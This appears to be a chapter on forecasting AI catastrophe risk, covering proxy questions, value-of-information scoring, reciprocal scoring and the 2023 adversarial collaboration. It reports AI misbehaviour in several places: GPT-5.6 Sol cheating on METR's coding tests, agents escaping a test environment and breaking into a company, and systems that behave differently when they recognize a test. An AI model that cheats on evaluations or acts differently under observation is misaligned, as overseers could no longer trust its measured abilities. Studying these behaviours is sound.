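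The details only partly fit the criteria. The agents acted outside a controlled environment, which is what the criteria mean by "in the wild". But escaping a test environment is different from resisting a shutdown attempt, and breaking into a company doesn't show that a system can plan its own replication. What the agents gained counts as acquired resources only if it would help them keep running or copy themselves. It is also unclear whether an AI company's investigation of its own agents would count as a project with similar aims to METR's.

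Nobody has to rule on the question before the end of 2030, but the attack is a good odd case for Vera and Otto to consider now. If both say it doesn't count, each should say whether it changed their view of W anyway. If it did, their question leaves out something that matters to them.

### What a proxy loses

A proxy is a measurable event that stands in for the claim people really disagree about. Suppose a crux has a 30% chance of being true, and a catastrophe is 40% likely if it is true and 5% likely if it is false. The overall risk is then 15.5%. Nobody can observe the crux, so two people agree on a proxy that fires in 80% of the cases where the crux is true and in 30% of those where it is false. If the proxy fires:

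P(crux | fires) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.53

P(catastrophe | fires) ≈ 0.53 × 0.40 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

If it doesn't fire, the chance that the crux is true falls to 11% and the risk to about 9%. Learning the truth about the crux would have moved the estimate to 40% or 5%, but learning about the proxy moves it only to 24% or 9%. (This assumes that the proxy says nothing about catastrophe except through the crux.)

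On average, resolving the crux would move the estimate by 14.7 percentage points, and resolving the proxy would move it by half that. The share of the average movement that a proxy preserves equals its hit rate minus its false alarm rate, here 80% − 30% = 50%. If a proxy is equally likely to resolve yes whether or not the crux is true, resolving it would not move the estimate at all, even if its resolution criteria are clear.

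Which error to reduce depends on which answer people need to trust. If the proxy's false alarm rate fell from 30% to 10%, a "yes" would be stronger evidence and would move the estimate to 32%, while a "no" would move it to 8%. If the proxy instead never missed a true case but kept its 30% false alarm rate, a "yes" would move the estimate to 26%, and a "no" would rule the crux out completely and move the estimate to 5%.

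People can also disagree about the proxy. Someone who expects systems to hide their abilities might think the proxy would come out positive in only 40% of true cases. That person would move only to 18% or 14%, and could look stubborn to a partner who had accepted the 80% figure. Both people should write down their hit and false alarm rates before anyone knows the answer. Even with better wording, the ARC Evals question would probably not have settled much, since Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that it would close about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic.

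### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A number from a respected tester seems like an ideal source, and METR's best-known number is the 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and works out how long a task, measured by the time people need for it, the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result, METR (2026) reported, depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World gives the three results:

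| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours (confidence interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. If Vera and Otto had asked whether any model would reach a time horizon of 40 hours by July 2026, the answer would have been "no" under the standard rule and "yes" under the other two. They could have specified the standard rule in advance, but it counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more often gets a lower score. Someone who worries about AI systems evading oversight may find the cheating more alarming than a high score, so the rate of cheating needs a separate question.

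The source also wasn't completely independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. That doesn't mean they changed the findings, but people who rely on a source should know who can delay or block its answer.

Tests can also become too easy. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours, so METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

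AI systems have outgrown this and other benchmarks without settling the argument about catastrophe, and the institute's forecasts from 2023 help to explain why. A benchmark helps to resolve a dispute only if someone's view of the risk depends on the score. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% whether or not AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030. The median skeptic also gave this a 70% chance of happening, compared with the median worried participant's 65%, so a skeptic like that would not be surprised to see AI pass coding tests.

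### How the format changes the answer

Two people can agree on the event and still give different numbers because they were asked in different ways. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

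The "1 in X" format makes very small chances easier to express, but the examples may also lead people to choose them. A percentage scale may lead people to give higher answers, since many will hesitate to write several zeros after a decimal point. The survey doesn't show which format produces answers closer to what people believe, or whether most of them had a definite belief.

A critic of the institute's later expert panel brought up this result in an online discussion. A coauthor of the panel report, speaking unofficially, agreed that framing matters in surveys but thought the critic was confusing the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities with the broader effects of wording. The coauthor said the panel was running its own tests of both.

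Switching between percentages and "1 in X" may matter much less for someone choosing between 20% and 30%, but the median skeptic in the 2023 project was at about 0.1%, where the difficulty is worst. If Vera answers in percentages and Otto in "1 in X", part of their gap may come from the format. Both should answer in both formats, a few days apart, and explain any large difference between their own two answers before they compare numbers with each other.

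The critic mainly objected to the answer options. The panel had asked experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. Even the slow one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no option for less progress than that. The author replied that experts only had to choose the best match, and that some had thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about the present can choose the same scenario for 2030 and expect quite different things.

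### Clusters of questions

Using several proxy questions can preserve more of a crux than using one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends clusters of short-term questions that are each strongly related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another.

To see why the weak links matter, suppose the earlier example had three proxies, each with the same 80% and 30% rates, and their errors were independent. If all three fired, the estimated risk would rise to 36%, and if none did, it would fall to about 5%. Either result would be nearly as informative as learning the truth about the crux. But the results would be mixed about 58% of the time, and the estimate would then be 21% if two fired and 8% if only one did. If the three proxies always gave the same result, they would be no better than one, and the estimate would again be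 24% or 9%.

A cluster for W could include these questions:

- Will testers find a system that behaves more safely when it recognizes a test?
- Will a serious incident involve an ability that earlier tests missed?
- Will a developer find dangerous autonomy in real use before testers do?

A single incident could produce a "yes" to both of the last two questions, so Vera and Otto shouldn't count the answers as independent evidence.

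Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that nobody knows how quickly the link between early signs and distant outcomes fades. People still have to choose the questions by judgment, and if every question in a cluster depends on the same mistaken assumption, the cluster will make them more confident in a wrong conclusion than a single question would.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions can't be scored against their outcomes. Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that governments didn't adopt. In reciprocal scoring, the organizer instead recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

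The idea is that someone who expects the other team to be careful and unbiased can do no better than to work out the true answer. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about both the truth, θ, and the average forecast of the others, f̄. If α is how much the truth matters to them and π is the size of the prize, their best forecast is:

f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

Here E means what the forecaster expects. If they expect the others to be unbiased, both expectations are the same, so they report their own best guess. But if they think the others will be 10 percentage points too high, and the prize matters to them four times as much as the truth, they should report a number 8 points above what they believe.

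Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. If three people win a prize for making the same forecast of pandemic deaths, they could all write zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this stops being a good strategy when everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always research the question properly. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on different teams can't coordinate.

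An experiment in June 2021 tested the method of rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters. It used questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first could win a prize for accuracy, the second for matching the panel, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, of people's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding agreement.

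The result is encouraging, but the experiment tested a somewhat different method. People in the second group predicted the answers of a separate panel rather than those of another team in the same position. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, therefore describes the experiment as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve. Neither team would have that incentive when forecasting a catastrophe by 2100, because no result would come soon enough to check their answers.

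The answer would also depend on whom the organizer recruited. If one team consisted of skeptics and the other of worried experts, each could win by learning the other's published estimate, which would test whether they understood each other but not who was right. If the organizer mixed the camps at random, the median would depend on how many people came from each. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They propose using reciprocal scores alongside questions with real answers, so researchers can at least check how well the scores correlate with accuracy over short periods.

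A forecast of how other people will answer a question can differ from the probability of the event itself. The institute asked its expert panel what share of members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist might see a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI and a 49% chance of almost no progress, and expect nearly everyone to agree in either case. For that panelist, the most likely share choosing "rapid" is close to 100%, although the chance of rapid progress is only 51%. The report's author at first defended the presentation as a form of scoring by agreement. After further criticism, the institute changed the report to say what share of the panel the experts expected to choose each scenario.

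## Measuring how much a question would change minds

To choose between forecasting questions, Vera and Otto need to compare how much they would learn from each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues set out two measures for this in their report on the 2023 forecasting project. Molly Hickman, a coauthor, describes value of information as how much one person expects to gain by finding out the answer, and value of discrimination as how much two people expect to converge when they find it out.

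### Value of information

Call the ultimate question U and the possible crux c. A forecaster gives three probabilities: that U happens, that c happens, and that U happens if c does. The probability of U if c doesn't happen follows from these:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

Rosenberg and colleagues then measure how far each answer would move the forecaster, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no event whose probability goes from q to p:

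KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Value of information (VOI) averages the two possible movements, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The value of information (VOI) of c is how much they expect their log score on U to improve if they learn the answer to c.

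The raw number is hard to interpret, so Rosenberg and colleagues also divide it by the most it could be. Nobody could learn more about U than by asking an oracle whether U will happen, which would be worth:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log[1 − P(U)]

The result is the question's percent of maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two forecasters who each consider a different question. The last three rows below apply the formulas to their numbers, using base-10 logarithms.

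| | Worried forecaster | Skeptical forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate of the risk | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Each pair of estimates averages back to the starting one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

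0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

During a call, one skeptic in the 2023 project noticed that their current forecast didn't equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later. They saw a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, so they concluded that it was too low and raised it tenfold.

The same rule limits how much someone with a very low estimate can expect to move. The probability of U after a "yes" can't be higher than P(U) / P(c), so someone at 0.1% who gives a question a 20% chance of "yes" can rise to at most 0.5%. They can assign at most a 1% chance to learning something that would bring them to 10%. Even the oracle would be worth about 70 times less to them than to someone at 25%. Judged by raw VOI, they would look closed-minded whatever they thought about the evidence.

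Percent of maximum corrects for this, but it can make small changes look important. The skeptic in the table scores almost twice as high as the worried forecaster, but the skeptic's estimate would move by less than one percentage point on average, compared with 7.5 points for the worried forecaster. It is best to report the estimates next to the score.

Influence diagrams also use a value of information, but there it means how much the information would improve someone's decision. The two values can differ. If Vera supports a pause whenever she puts the risk above 5%, an answer that lowered her estimate from 40% to 20% would have a high VOI as a measure of belief change, but she would still support a pause.

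### Red flags

Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, would raise that to 50% if an AI system took over a country's army, and gives such a takeover a 1 in 1,000 chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call this event a red flag, meaning that it would change someone's mind a lot but is very unlikely to happen, though many people would call it a crux. It scores about 3% of the maximum, less than a third of the score for the skeptic's question in the table, even though a "yes" to that question would raise the estimate only to 3.37%.

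Red flags are still worth writing down, because people should know in advance what would alarm them. But they are bad questions to spend a month investigating, since the answer will almost certainly be "no" and everyone already expects that.

### Value of discrimination

VOI treats one person at a time. Two people might each learn a great deal from an answer and end up further apart than before, so value of discrimination (VOD) measures the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues define the disagreement between estimates a and b by adding what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's view, if the other were right:

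D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

For a yes-or-no question, this simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [P*(c) × D if c + P*(not c) × D if not c]

The two people may disagree about how likely c is, so P* is a compromise between their probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate P* by converting both probabilities to odds and taking the geometric mean. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement expresses VOD as a percent of its maximum.

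In their example, Alice is nearly certain that AGI is coming, and Bob is nearly certain that it isn't.

| | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of doom | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of doom with AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of doom without AGI | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement starts at 0.59 × log(148.5), or about 1.28. It falls to zero if AGI arrives, because Bob moves to 60%, and rises to about 1.5 if AGI doesn't arrive. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, since odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.76, and VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum.

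A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux: two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. If VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux and they should expect to disagree more. Suppose Vera and Otto both give some research result a 50% chance. Vera's estimate would rise from 10% to 18% if the result came out badly and fall to 2% if it came out well, but Otto's would stay at 1% either way. Their expected disagreement would increase by 23%. The question would still help explain Vera's view, but it would be a bad choice for reducing their disagreement.

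Two people who give c the same probability can't have a convergent crux, whatever they would conclude from the answer. This follows from the joint convexity of KL divergence. This result shows why a double crux has to be a claim the two people disagree about.

Vera and Otto disagree about W, the warning claim. W scores 13% of the maximum VOI for Vera and 17% for Otto, and resolving it should reduce their disagreement by about 62%. These figures are much higher than those for most real questions (the ARC Evals question would reduce disagreement by only about 5%), partly because the numbers are invented and partly because W can't be checked by any particular date.

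Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one side expects the *other* to learn, by combining the first side's probability of a "yes" with the other side's reactions. Otto thinks W is 95% likely to be true, so he doesn't expect to learn much from the answer. Replacing his 95% with Vera's 70% makes the VOI about five times as high. She therefore expects him to learn more than he does, and they could bet on the answer.

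### The Conditional Trees study

Researchers can use a score for questions to test ways of producing them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot. They usually did this for three dates in turn, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a simple belief network in which each branch shows how an event would multiply the risk.

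The interviewers didn't ask for precise wording. They and several colleagues later turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, sometimes removing conditions to make a "yes" less improbable. Eight skeptical superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent around 20 minutes each on a smaller set. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each one.

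The table shows the average percent of maximum VOI for some of them.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
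| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

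For the superforecasters, the study's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the study's 13 questions were more informative than all ten platform questions.

The interview questions also covered different subjects from the platform questions. Alignment and harm from AI made up 40% of the topic labels that McCaslin and colleagues gave to their 75 questions, compared with 19% for the platform questions. The platforms had more questions about AI capabilities, investment and politics.

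Seven of the superforecasters also forecast all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. On average, they thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as they currently believed if all four went badly, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. By the time of this exercise, two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold over a few months, which took the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. Those two changes were larger than most of the individual questions would have caused.

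### How much can eight raters show?

The study gives some reason to think that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than picking popular ones. This is unsurprising, because platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. The "nine times" figure is much less certain.

Without one superforecaster's rating, the advantage of the 2030 questions would fall from nine times to roughly six. The question about AI systems shutting people out of money and voting scored 25% for that person and about 0.5% on average for the other seven, which gave an overall average of 3.55%. This person gave the event a 1 in 200 chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so the question scored very high. When a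 forecaster's initial risk estimate is close to zero, percent of maximum can give a high score to a question about an event they consider very unlikely.

The ratings weren't stable either. For the 2030 questions, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between a person's one-minute scores and their 20-minute scores two months later. The revenue question scored zero for every superforecaster in the first round, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next. Some of the wording had changed, and events may have changed some minds, but these can't explain all of the difference. For the later dates the correlation was 0.99, largely because one person twice gave an extremely high score to the question about a million deaths.

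The comparison also gave the interview questions an advantage, because most of them had passed a screening for how informative they were, while McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions for popularity. The screening may not have helped much, though, since the early scores for 2030 barely predicted the later ones. A fairer test would compare random questions from both sources.

The eight raters were all skeptics, with an average estimate of about 0.25%. For the concerned experts, a popular platform question about machines matching human intelligence ranked third out of 13. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group. They warn readers not to put too much weight on the ratings, and say that the forecasters often struggled at first to give logically consistent conditional forecasts. In their survey, they asked people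 to revise any answers for which P(c) × P(U | c) exceeded P(U).

VOI also depends on people correctly predicting how an answer would change their minds. Nobody has yet compared these predictions with real changes of mind, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing so once the 2030 questions resolve. They put four of the highest-scoring questions and the extinction question on Metaculus and Manifold, partly to find out whether anyone would forecast them. They suspected the questions were too complicated to be much fun. Two of the four have deadlines in 2030 and the other two in 2050.

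### Different models, different questions

The question about aligned AI shows why the two groups' scores differ so much. The experts think a world without an aligned AGI in 2070 would probably have a dangerous one, so a "yes" would multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5 on average. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken a "yes" to mean that nobody had built any AGI.

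A warning event can also either raise or lower people's estimates of risk. The experts would have nearly doubled their estimates if AI systems had shut people out of money and voting. A reader of the study's summary wondered why, since a frightening event might also make governments act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. The concerned participants in the 2023 project, many of whom had similar backgrounds, would have become less worried after a series of disasters that killed people or destroyed property.

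*Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman and Agrawal, 2025) starts from two problems in forecasting new technologies and their effects on society: experts disagree about causes as well as probabilities, and it is hard to get anyone to state their beliefs as numbers. The paper proposes finding out what people think by looking for mutual information between questions, meaning how much they would learn about one from the answer to another. VOI is the mutual information between a crux and the ultimate question, but the same calculation works for any two questions.

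Suppose Vera and Otto both think there is an 80% chance that AI abilities will grow gradually. Otto would put W at 99% if they do and 79% if they don't, which gives a weighted average of 95%, his current estimate. Vera would put W at 70% either way, because she expects capable systems to recognize tests however slowly they arrive. Learning the pace of progress would therefore change Otto's estimate of W but not Vera's. If they compared only their probabilities of gradual progress, they would think they agreed on the subject. Vera needs a question about whether systems behave differently in tests, which a single list of questions ranked by a group average could easily omit.

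Scores also can't replace reasons. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* praises the institute's 2023 project for doing more than others to explain forecasts, but its author still couldn't use the cruxes to update their own model of the world. That criticism seems fair, because a score of 5% shows that an answer matters to somebody, but readers need the argument behind the score to judge whether the answer should matter to them.

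The main practical obstacle is the amount of labor required. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking about fewer events in each interview, writing only one or two questions from it, and perhaps using language models to generate or screen questions. A language model could also fill in the three probabilities for thousands of candidate questions, and software could check that they were consistent. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and researchers can score a conditional forecast in the usual way only if its condition comes true. A fair test would therefore give a model many short-term questions. If it made 1,000 conditional forecasts whose conditions each had a 20% chance of coming true, researchers could expect to score about 200 of them, and could compare the results with those of human forecasters on the same questions.

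## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues developed these scores for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree settle in advance on a procedure and on the evidence that would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and it is probably the most thorough attempt so far to find cruxes between people who worry about an AI catastrophe and people who don't. It followed a 2022 tournament in which four months of discussion barely moved either specialists or superforecasters toward the other side, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged properly, or that nobody had put the case for concern well, and the institute designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations.

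### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

All eleven skeptics had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organizers chose these nine superforecasters and two domain experts for their well-argued forecasts and cooperative manner. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely.

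Choosing people this far apart makes sense in a search for cruxes, but it affects what the results can show. The project included few people with middling estimates. The skeptics had already taken part in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments, so the project probably favored people whom the usual arguments don't persuade. Most of the skeptics were professional-grade forecasters and the concerned participants were mainly specialists, so differences between the camps could be due to occupation.

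The organizers asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the project would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics began by reading essays on AI risk, including Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe a similar program to teach the concerned group the skeptics' arguments.

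Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

Participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organizers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions, which concerned METR's tests for dangerous abilities, AI regulation, two AI disasters of increasing size, and explosive economic growth. The growth question resolves by 2070 and the others by 2030.

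### How far the estimates moved

These are the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

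The gap between the two camps' medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The medians also moved closer in relative terms, since the concerned median was 250 times the skeptical one at the start and 167 times at the end, but the ratio between the means hardly changed (53 to 52). The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typo. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six cited the policy response. One of them had halved an estimate of 60%, partly because leading figures had signed a public statement about the risk. Another said the change came from thinking harder about regulation, and the discussions may have prompted that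 thinking.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which isn't necessarily a more hopeful view. The third gave no reason.

Outside events probably caused much of the movement, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group. Small changes are also common in this kind of project. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had new studies to learn from, while the participants in the AI project mostly had each other's arguments.

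### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organize their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. One is that the camps hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand what the other side was saying.

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. The skeptics argued that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed the same arguments for the skeptics' side. One of them also listed the argument that "dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels", which is close to W. The skeptics could also explain why the concerned participants thought alignment was difficult and why they expected commercial pressure to make developers careless.

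The skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the argument that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with this argument. Soares and Carlsmith had the same disagreement over premise chains, about whether people survive by default or only if many things go right. A skeptic who hadn't understood this argument could repeat all the others correctly and still not see why anyone would put the risk at 25%.

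Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against the poor-engagement explanation "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organizers compared the lists themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, but people can be satisfied with someone who is polite and has misunderstood them. The results do make the simplest version of the explanation unlikely, since these skeptics spent weeks on the case for concern, could restate most of it, and still put the risk near 0.1%.

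### What would they learn by 2030?

The camps might instead expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, learning what happened by 2030 should bring them much closer together. The question that did most to narrow the gap was the ARC Evals one, about METR's tests for dangerous abilities. It would close an estimated 5% or so of the gap, based on a typical pair whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

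| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael's compromise probability of a "yes" is about 22%, so the expected gap between them is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they calculated the 5% on their logarithmic measure and then applied it to the gap in points.) A "yes" would widen the gap. The expected gap shrinks only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael.

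The question's effect on disagreement varied widely between pairs. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the best convergent crux was one of the two versions of this question. Learning the answer would remove 23% of the disagreement between the participants called Flint and Riley, but a few other pairs should expect to disagree more once they know it.

The two camps also found different questions informative. The table shows how informative some questions were to the median member of each camp, as a percentage of the information they would get from an oracle's answer to the ultimate question.

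| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 0% | 2.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0% | 2.04% |
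| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 0% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0% | 0% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than a reason to conform. That is sensible, but the question is an unsatisfying crux because it leaves that evidence unspecified. The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent in the study. Learning the answer would increase a typical pair's disagreement by about 10% in expectation, because the concerned person would react to it and the skeptic wouldn't.

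The camps' median probabilities differed most on the question about compulsory testing, at 80% for the concerned camp and 10% for the skeptical one. Yet the answer wouldn't have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. Vera and Otto could disagree just as sharply about such a law without getting any closer to W, since a law that requires tests doesn't show that the tests work.

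There are several reasons not to conclude that the next few years hardly matter. Participants never forecast the risk on the assumption that several of the events had happened together, so nobody knows how much of the gap a combination would close. The skeptics' initial forecasts were so low that they couldn't expect to move far on any one question. Someone may also write better questions. In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues, two people put the risk at 1% and 40%, mainly because they disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Learning the answer would remove about 99% of their disagreement in expectation. The example shows that Rosenberg and colleagues go too far when they suggest that no single question could do much for people who disagree this strongly, because if one existed, they would already disagree less.

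The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, a "yes" would have raised their median estimate of the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on a revised version of the question, a "yes" would have lowered it to 17%. One of them would have gone to 90% and another to 6%, so the median is a poor summary of the group's views.

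People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but a few then lowered their estimates substantially because governments had begun to take AI seriously. This isn't quite a contradiction, since a specific policy is different from a general shift in governments' attitudes, but Rosenberg and colleagues still count it as a reason to doubt that people will react to events as they predict.

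### A gap of 405 years

The camps agreed surprisingly well about when powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the organizers asked by what year AI would replace people as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the eleven skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

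In forecasts and follow-up calls, the skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They thought the last few percent of tasks might take far longer than the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots might lag well behind software, and that an AI system would need physical abilities to control physical resources. Two skeptics doubted that systems could learn enough from text, and said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. The median skeptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

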